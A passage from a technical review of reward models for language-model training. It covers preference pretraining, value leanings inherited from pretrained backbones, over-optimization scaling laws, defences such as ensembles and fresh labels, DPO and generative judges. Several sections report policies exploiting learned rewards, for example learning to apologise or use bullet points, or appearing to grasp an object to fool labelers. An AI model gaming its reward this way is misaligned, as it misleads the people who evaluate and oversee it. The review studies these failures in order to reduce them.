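For ordinary chat, pretraining and the human judgements were nearly enough. On hard chat, where many of the worse answers have subtle flaws, the version with only pretraining barely beat guessing, and on safety it scored about 20 points below the others. All four versions had the same pretraining and learned from the same judgements, so that gap must come from the training between those two stages. The backbone can evidently supply a good deal of judgement that it didn't get from pretraining. More of this training isn't always better, since the steps after supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores by 3% to 5%.

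### An extra stage of training on votes

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried to get more out of expensive human comparisons by first adding a stage they called preference model pretraining. After ordinary pretraining, they trained the network on millions of pairs that the public had in effect already judged: Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits reverted as suspected vandalism. They then trained it on a small set of comparisons for the task they cared about.

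Askell and colleagues tested the extra stage on summaries, on choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and on five sets of moral questions. With 500 comparisons for the final task, the extra stage clearly raised accuracy for models above about a billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the large models still gained, though less. They show the size of these gains only in charts.

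The percentages in their text are about how to present the votes. In the obvious format, the network learns that answer A outranks answer B. In the other, software turns each such pair into two:

- A labelled "good" beats A labelled "bad"
- B labelled "bad" beats B labelled "good"

The second format gave 5% higher accuracy than the first after 500 comparisons and 2% higher after 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspect that the network learns too rigid a ranking from Stack Exchange and must partly unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently. A test on synthetic data appeared to confirm this.

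Ordinary pretraining already included text from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. The experiment mostly added people's votes and reverts, so it shows how well human judgements carry over from one subject to another, but doesn't isolate what unlabelled text contributes.

### Fifteen million votes

In *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) scaled this stage up to 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers and backbones of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. In a preliminary test, they trained one 7-billion-parameter model on pairs from the whole site and another only on pairs from the mathematics board. The general model correctly predicted 62.8% of users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and the mathematics model correctly predicted 62.9%.

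Votes on proofs contain no direct information about what makes a good birthday poem. Presumably the pretrained backbone already represented qualities that good proofs and good poems share, such as clarity or completeness, and the votes taught the model to reward them.

The full-scale runs give some evidence that the backbone's knowledge matters. Three models were trained on the same votes and evaluated on six tests with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, code and science. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any test, however many votes it was trained on. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. Votes for correct answers can teach a model to prefer correctness only if it can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and the smaller backbones probably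 couldn't. A larger network may also reason better or learn more from each vote, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on ordinary preference data, with and without the voting stage. These are accuracies for the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on either about 7,000 or about 800,000 comparisons.

| Test | Small set alone | Votes, then small set | Large set alone | Votes, then large set |
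|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (RewardBench) | 88.0 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 96.8 |
| Well-written but wrong answers | 78.9 | 86.6 | 83.4 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 70.7 | 76.0 | 76.6 | 80.4 |
| Users' choices on Chatbot Arena | 63.3 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| Following exact instructions | 58.8 | 57.3 | 62.1 | 62.4 |

On reasoning, the votes added 8.4 points with the small set and 0.9 with the large one. A team can therefore also get much of the benefit of a better starting point from more labels.

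Predictions of people's taste barely changed, and in the voting stage itself they didn't improve with more data at any model size. Wang and colleagues suspect that a conflict over style is the reason. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won and 57% of those in which the shorter one had. It gradually learned to rely less on length, which made it better at judging Stack Exchange answers but perhaps worse at predicting the choices of people who like long ones. More votes didn't help even after a statistical correction for style, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

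### Pretraining a reward model without verdicts

Votes are still opinions about quality. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, removed opinions from the extra stage altogether. Their method, POLAR, starts from InternLM2.5, a pretrained language model. Software collects answers to the same prompt from many different language models, and the network scores answers two at a time. It learns to give a higher score when both come from the same model:

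loss = −log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B₁))

Here A₁ and A₂ are answers from one model and B₁ is an answer from another. The expression has the form of the Bradley–Terry loss, but it doesn't label either model as better. Afterwards, people rank three answers, and the network learns to score the best answer paired with the second-best above the best paired with the worst. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the score of the policy's answer paired with a good reference answer.

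To find out what each part added, Dou and colleagues trained one policy on several rewards and averaged its results on 20 benchmarks. The policy began at 56.5. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same human rankings, raised it to 59.7. Adding reference answers raised it to 60.8, and then adding the extra stage raised it to 63.2. The extra stage accounts for 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained, though it contains no judgement about which answers are good. It presumably teaches the reward model to notice finer differences between answers, which is more a reading skill than a set of values.

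The reward models without this stage were still competitive at predicting human preferences, and fell behind only when used to train a policy. Tests that only check whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher may therefore understate how much a backbone contributes.

Better labels can make up for a much smaller backbone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and 40 million preference pairs, of which 26 million passed curation. The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model on average across seven benchmarks. The two models also had different backbones, which may explain part of the improvement. People labelled only some of the data, and language models labelled the rest under human guidance. Those language models were also pretrained, and their biases can enter a reward model through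 its labels.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

In 2025, Brian Christian and colleagues found a hint that pretrained backbones have their own leanings about what is good. They asked ten open reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

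Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring every token on every version would have taken too much computing, so for this test they scored 263 words from the dictionary on the same ten reward models.

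When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were moderate, with a lot of overlap between the two groups. Cohen's d was between 0.40 and 0.43, so the groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from the group that favoured a type of word would rank higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time.

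The difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models is also only relative, since both groups scored communion words, such as love, higher than agency words, such as freedom. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 and 2.33.

When the question asked for the worst thing, the order reversed, as it should if the scores reflect what the words mean. If Llama-based models simply gave agency words high scores in any context, they would have done so here too. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher as answers to both questions, although a model that favours loyalty should rank it lower as the worst thing in the world.

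The ten models also differed in size, developer and training data. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examined a different leaning. It found that reward models slightly favoured text written by the language model they were built on, even when comparing models trained on the same preference data.

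### Turning two language models into a reward

If the leaning comes from the backbone, it should be visible before anyone trains a reward model. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that the chat versions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama each gave to 82 of the dictionary's nouns as the answer. The same split appeared, and it reversed again for the worst thing. The split also appeared in the versions that had only been pretrained.

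They then compared whole vocabularies by working backwards from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for r shows which reward would turn one model, π₁, into another, π₂:

r = β log(π₂ / π₁)

plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. This is called an implicit reward, because nobody trained it and it exists only as a difference between two models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that π₁ answers "Love" with probability 0.6 and "Freedom" with probability 0.1, while π₂ answers them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4. With β = 1, the implicit reward is log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10 for "Love" and log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 for "Freedom". The gap is 2.48, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 92% probability that "Freedom" is preferred to "Love".

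The formula can give rare tokens extreme scores. If π₁ gives a code fragment a probability of one in a trillion and π₂ gives it one in a hundred million, the fragment's implicit reward is 9.2, far above that of "Freedom", though neither model is likely to write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. In the example, "Freedom" gets 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.35, "Love" gets 0.4 × −1.10 = −0.44, and the code fragment gets almost nothing. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and all ten ranked at the top.

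In the comparison from the small Gemma to the small Llama, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 tokens, "Love" scored second lowest, and a pair of asterisks used for bold type scored lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma and seven Llama chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size. All of these comparisons used the same question.

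### The same comparisons on different backbones

The controlled experiment trained reward models from the same two small chat models, using the same preference data and settings for each. One set of runs used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, and another used between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback.

In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first snapshot, after 1,000 updates of 16 comparisons each. Training on the labels then narrowed the gap, but part of it remained when the rankings settled about a third of the way through training. As the gap narrowed, the Gemma-based model's scores rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy".

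A reward model can inherit a leaning even though its head starts out with random weights, probably because the early comparisons train the head to pick out whatever the backbone already represents as good. That representation would be slightly closer to love in one backbone and to freedom in the other. Christian and colleagues haven't traced the mechanism and say that doing so will need tools for examining the inside of the network.

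More data reduced the gap, and the source of the data made little difference. They estimated that overcoming the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. In the Skywork run, that gap seemed, if anything, to widen.

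The other exception was a pair of reward models from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. The models had been trained on more than 630,000 comparisons and still showed a striking gap. Yang's team keeps the original word-predicting layer next to the reward head and penalizes the backbone for losing its ability to write. This may also preserve the backbone's leanings, but Christian and colleagues didn't test the penalty separately.

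### Do the values come from pretraining?

Christian and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates value biases that preference modelling can't readily overcome. The controlled runs show that the backbone affects which words a reward model favours, since nothing else important differed between them. They are weaker evidence about pretraining itself, because every reward model in those runs started from a chat version, and Ahrabian's results show how much a developer's later training can change a reward model's judgement. The split in the pretrained versions' word probabilities is good evidence that the leaning begins in pretraining, but it doesn't establish how much of the final gap pretraining causes.

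The "can't readily overcome" claim depends on the training method. The experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. This saves memory but limits how much the backbone can change. Training for the early reward models for GPT-2 and its successors updated the whole backbone, and doing the same here might close the gap with fewer comparisons. Even with LoRA, about 100,000 comparisons largely closed the Llama–Gemma gap, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 collection has about 245 times as many curated pairs as the largest run used.

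The comparisons may also have rarely covered the question. People who label chatbot answers mostly choose between things like two explanations of a tax form, and hardly ever between freedom and love. If the labels don't cover a question, the reward model's judgement rests on the backbone's associations, and a leaning can survive because no label corrected it. Such a leaning would be easier to change than it looks, but perhaps no less important in practice, since every set of labels leaves most questions uncovered.

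Christian and colleagues also did not train a policy on these rewards. They expect the difference to affect a chatbot's behaviour because the highest-scoring words differ, but their evidence is mainly single-word answers, and a policy that writes whole paragraphs is also rewarded for many other qualities.

Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in architecture and vocabulary as well as in the text they trained on. Isolating the effect of the text would require pretraining the same network on two different collections, skipping the chat training, and then training a reward model from each on the same comparisons, updating all the weights. Models of about a billion parameters might be large enough, since the difference between Llama and Gemma was already visible at that size.

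## Did pretraining stop policies from exploiting the learned reward?

Pretraining did not stop policies from exploiting the learned reward, although a reward model built on a large language model can take more optimization before it fails. In the 2018 Atari experiments, the predicted reward from a frozen network kept rising while the game score collapsed. A small network that learned everything from a few thousand labels would likely have gaps like that. A pretrained network should be harder to exploit because it can already identify, for example, who apologised to whom in a Reddit post.

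Stiennon and colleagues tested this on summarization. They trained policies against one frozen reward model, an earlier version of their final one, and varied the KL penalty to control how far each policy moved from the starting model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written references. A little optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

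The team also compared reward models with ROUGE using best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimization. Summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen by any of the reward models. But ROUGE is a formula that involves neither pretraining nor training on human labels, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference.

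### Why quality rises before it falls

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a reward that looks accurate can steer a policy toward worse answers. A prompt has three possible answers, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2%. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. If we assume that only the third answer has this feature, with a score of 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

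The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives these results:

| Policy | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| KL penalty of strength 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| KL penalty of strength 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

Light optimization mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which the reward model ranks correctly. Strong optimization makes the policy give the third answer most of the time. A test on the starting model's outputs would hardly reveal the problem, because only one in 50 is of the third kind. A better backbone presumably leaves fewer answers like this, but a policy can still exploit the reward if one remains.

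### A reward model in place of people

Measuring this curve precisely would take a huge number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimized a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

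They measured how far the policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's gold score set to 0, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers, and this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves, and β describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce that improvement.

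R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd log d. The slope of d log d is log d + 1, so the slope of R is α − β log d − β. This is zero when log d = α/β − 1, or d = e^(α/β − 1).

The table works through both formulas with invented values.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
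| Values | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 0.5, β = 0.2 |
| Peak distance d | 2.5 | e^1.5 = 4.48 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 20.1 |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β = 1.25 | βd = 0.90 |
| KL divergence where the gold score is back to 0 | 25 | 148 |

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The peak in the example therefore comes at about 1,400 answers per prompt, and losing all of the improvement would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because the KL divergence can keep growing for as long as training continues. It also requires a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, so KL divergences are comparable only within one method.

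Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the initial policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried were worse at predicting results farther from that policy.

### What moves the peak

In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size of proxy, while β fell steadily as the proxies grew. Because β is inside the exponent, a small decrease in it has a large effect. In the example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the best gold score from 0.90 to 1.55.

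This is good evidence that larger reward models are harder to exploit. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because every proxy started from a pretrained GPT-3-style model. The larger ones had more capacity and had probably also learned more from the same kind of text.

Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients by separating two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with a quarter of the gold score's variance. Each additional point of proxy score then brings 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 points of gold score on average. This kind of noise slows the gold score's rise but can never make it fall, so the fall must have another cause. They think the main cause is that the policy leaves the region covered by the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well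 after it stops helping. They expect β to reflect mostly this second kind of error.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing. Training repeatedly on the same labels made little difference. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons to cross the threshold, though the team had other internal results that contradicted this.

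Gao's team found no neat formula for the effect of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and pretrained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each with a reward head. In their mathematical model, the possible gain in quality is at most

σ√(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where σ is the spread in quality among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the labels from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. That is a gain of 37% for 500 times as many labels.

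The useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of M, the number of labels, so ten times as many labels increase it by only about 2.3 units. In the experiments, the peak gold score grew roughly with √(log M), although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The team used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers, without training a policy or collecting human judgments.

### What each defence prevents

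Fresh labels are the oldest defence, and in the Atari experiments they prevented persistent reward hacking. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing the total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is βd log k more than a single round gives. In the example, covering the same distance of 4.48 in four rounds adds 1.24 to a score of 0.90. This is an idealised estimate, and it can't hold for any number of rounds. Fresh labels also don't remove the loss from random noise, which is part of α.

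*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes another way to keep a reward model up to date. In one case, a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The policy's hidden states differed clearly between answers that exploited the reward and normal ones. The method therefore feeds these hidden states to the reward model and keeps adapting it during training.

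Ensembles protect against errors that differ from one reward model to the next. Christiano et al. averaged three networks in 2017. Aouad et al. cite later studies of ensembles for language models by Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al., the second of which concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Averaging can't correct a mistake that every member makes, and reward models with the same backbone and labels are likely to share some mistakes.

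In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, even with a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It can keep a policy from going past the peak, but only if somebody knows roughly where the peak is. Gao and colleagues warn that their result for the penalty may be sensitive to their training settings.

A larger reward model makes fewer of the errors that β measures, so the policy can be optimized further before quality peaks, but quality still falls after that.

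Doing without a reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization either. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, over-optimization can appear before training finishes its first pass through the data.

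### Accurate reward models and good policies

Training a policy against every available reward model takes a lot of compute, so teams usually choose one by its accuracy on a benchmark. This works well for best-of-n. *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen answers across 113 reward models.

The benchmark works less well for reinforcement learning. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, it identified the worst ones, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced poor policies because they and the policies they trained had started from different models. In one case, the reward model started from Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 and the policy from Tülu 3. Both starting models had the same pretraining, so the mismatch must have come from later training.

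Benchmark accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, even though some errors hardly affect the policy and others ruin it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights errors by the harm they do to training. The weighted score usually predicts the policy's performance better than accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

A generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text, can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks, including scores of 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with the slightly more accurate model collapsed, while the other kept improving.

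The judge behind the collapse gave unsound reasons for 37% of its correct verdicts on RewardBench 2, compared with 20% for the other judge. For example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but its reason is that the reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to use bullet points rather than express sympathy.

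Across the reward models in the study, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's performance. A score that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also graded the reward models against them.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar gap in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes for stories, then trained smaller judges on its verdicts. Some judges reasoned in writing before they answered, and others gave only an answer. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but policies trained with the answer-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points,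 which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons.

Even between versions of the same judge, the more accurate one did not always train the better policy. A reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more quality after their peak, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60 for the other policies.

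This doesn't establish that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently and the gold judge was itself answer-only. A different, much larger judge compared stories from two of the matched pairs and preferred those from the answer-only runs in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even.

Larger answer-only judges trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy, which agrees with Gao's results. Two other findings agree less well. Gao's team found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With a reasoning judge, Raychev's 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and the 4-billion-parameter one after about 320, though this doesn't directly contradict Gao's finding because steps and KL divergence are different measures. The weakest KL restraint that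 Raychev and colleagues tried also gave the best policy, so a strong restraint can reduce quality more than it protects it.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained two reward models, one generative and one with a reward head, from the same 3-billion-parameter model and the same labels. The generative one was much better at ranking answers, but most of its advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning. They attribute this loss to the step that converts the generative model's verdict into a number. When they built the reward from rankings of several answers instead, the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, rose from 35.8% to 41.3%.

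### Errors in the labels

All experiments with a gold model measure how well a reward model copies its labeler. They can't detect the labeler's mistakes, because the gold model is right by definition. One of Gao's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 100 answers to choose from, a small proxy picked one about a tornado. The proxy scored it 0.90 and the gold model −0.34, so this was the proxy's error. With 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about a pothole. The gold model scored that at 0.55, above "A sponge" at 0.48. This counts as an improvement in the experiment, but a sponge is the riddle's standard answer, so the gold model was wrong to score the pothole higher.

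When a policy exploits a reward learned from human labels, the error may be in the reward model or in the labels themselves. One way to tell is to show the policy's outputs to the people who supplied the labels. Stiennon's labelers disliked the over-optimized summaries, so the reward model had failed to predict their preferences. Ziegler's labelers approved of the summaries that copied the source text, so the error was in their labels.

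Sometimes the labels and the reward model both contribute to a bias. Some of the bias towards length in Stiennon's reward model was probably already in the labels, and the reward model added more.

Larger backbones, ensembles and fresh labels bring a reward model closer to its labelers' judgements. They don't help when a policy fools the labelers, as the simulated hand did by only appearing to grasp an object.

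Random mistakes are less serious. Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse about a third of their labels, and the peak score still grew with the number of labels in roughly the same way.

Even correct comparisons can miss a problem that both stories share. In one of Raychev's answer-only runs, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. The judge compared two stories by the same policy, and by that point both would usually have had that opening, so the comparison couldn't penalize it.

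## Where is the scalar head still used, and what has replaced it?

A reward head on a pretrained language model is still the most common design for a reward model. Lambert describes it as the default in the September 2026 version of his textbook, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* mentions backbones from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. Scoring an answer this way takes little compute, because the network processes each answer only once.

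PPO's value function has a similar head, and so does an outcome reward model, which estimates at every token the chance that a solution will end in the right answer. A process reward model has three outputs instead of one, and marks each finished step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. Lambert traces outcome models to a 2021 project on school mathematics, whose head had only two parameters, which rescaled and shifted the output of the word-predicting layer.

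In Lambert's account, preference training is now only one of three stages in turning a pretrained model into a chatbot, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Developers can now do even preference training without a scalar head.

### Reading the reward from the policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the policy's own probabilities as the score. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, written here in full:

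π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^(r/β) / Z(x)

The normalising constant Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers to prompt x add up to 1. Computing it would mean adding up ρ · e^(r/β) over every possible answer. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10^352 possible answers of 75 tokens, so nobody can do this. Solving for the reward gives the log ratio that Christian's team used to compare Llama with Gemma, with its constant written out:

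r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which becomes

loss = −log σ( β log [ π(chosen) / ρ(chosen) ] − β log [ π(rejected) / ρ(rejected) ] )

Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy is e^2 (about 7) times as likely as the starting model to write the chosen answer and e^−3 (about a twentieth) times as likely to write the rejected one. Multiplying the exponents by β gives scores of 0.2 and −0.3. The gap of 0.5 means a 62% chance that the person prefers the chosen answer, and a loss of 0.47. Widening the gap lowers the loss. Because the scores are computed from the policy's probabilities, the update that widens the gap trains the policy.

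DPO needs two networks, the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model, whereas PPO normally needs four. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes DPO as efficient and stable but points out that its comparisons are fixed, so they aren't updated as the policy changes. The same problem caused the endless Pong rallies.

The log ratio can also serve as a reward model for ranking other answers. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that it consistently did worse than an explicitly trained reward model, with backbones of 2 to 7 billion parameters. To find out why, Razin, Lin and colleagues built both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with the same comparisons and loss (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025).

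Razin and colleagues tested one suspected reason, that the log ratio has a harder task because raising a correct answer's score also makes the policy more likely to write it. They used a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The solver must find a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Given one valid and one invalid route, the log ratio scored the valid one higher 99.3% of the time, and the reward head did so 98.0% of the time. Yet the policy behind the log ratio never wrote a valid route. The log ratio's score depends on how much an answer's probability has grown, not on how large it is. If the probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the score rises by 6.9β, but the policy will still almost never write the answer.

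Razin's team found a better explanation in how each score is computed. A reward head computes its score from the hidden state, which is probably similar for "the sofa is broken" and "the couch has a broken leg", so training that raises the score of one tends to raise the score of the other. The log ratio is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one sentence may leave it unchanged or lower it for the other. In their tests, the reward head was more robust when they paraphrased or translated the answers. But when they trained on general chat data and tested on mathematics and code, the log ratio did about as well or better. The 2024 finding therefore seems too broad, although the reward head does make better use of the backbone's knowledge that different words can mean the same thing.

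### Verdicts in words

A generative reward model keeps the pretrained model's word-predicting layer. Developers give it a user's request, one or two answers and instructions for judging them, and it writes a critique followed by a verdict. Lambert reprints the instructions for MT-Bench, a chatbot test, under which the judge should consider accuracy, depth and creativity, ignore the length and order of the answers, and finish with a code for the better answer or a tie.

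A developer can change the criteria by editing these instructions, whereas Ouyang's team would have had to collect new comparisons. A scalar head can also use written criteria if they are part of its input. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on rewards for several kinds of media, adds an optional description of the user's preferences to its scalar model's input. The project also trained a generative model to make the scoring easier to interpret. A written critique keeps information that a single number loses, but its reasons can be unsound even when the verdict is right.

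Reinforcement learning still needs a numerical reward. A judge can write a score, or developers can ask it whether an answer is good and use the probability of the token "Yes". If the judge only compares pairs, the number of verdicts grows quickly with the number of answers. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 verdicts, while scoring each answer separately takes eight. *IRPM* (2026) addresses this by training a judge on pairs but having it score each answer separately. During training, the judge produces several outputs for the chosen answer and several for the rejected one, and the training signal comes from comparing the two groups.

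Early specialised judges learned to imitate the verdicts of stronger models. Many recent ones are trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded when their verdict matches the human label. Nobody has to label the reasoning, so the judge can learn any reasoning that leads to the right verdicts.

According to Lambert, generative reward models tend to score below existing reward models in tests of how well they judge. The gap is smaller in some results from 2026. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University and the company Meituan, trains one model that can either pick answer A or B with its first token or reason in writing before it decides. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements for this model and for Skywork-Reward-V2, which has a reward head on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone.

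| Judge | Training examples | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head (Skywork) | 20 million | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| First token only | 20,000 | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Written reasoning | 20,000 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Reasoning only when unsure | 20,000 | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |

The model that writes out its reasoning averages one point higher and was trained on about a thousandth as many examples. Its lead comes entirely from RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content and ignores differences in style. The reward head did better on the other two benchmarks. Wu and colleagues tested their own model, while the Skywork scores probably come from Skywork's own paper.

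The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward head, because the two teams used different data. The first-token verdict also isn't quite equivalent to a reward head, since the model reads both answers together and chooses through its word-predicting layer. The two middle rows isolate the effect of reasoning fairly well, because they come from the same model. Reasoning added 6.6 points on average and raised the time per verdict from 0.12 to 27 seconds.

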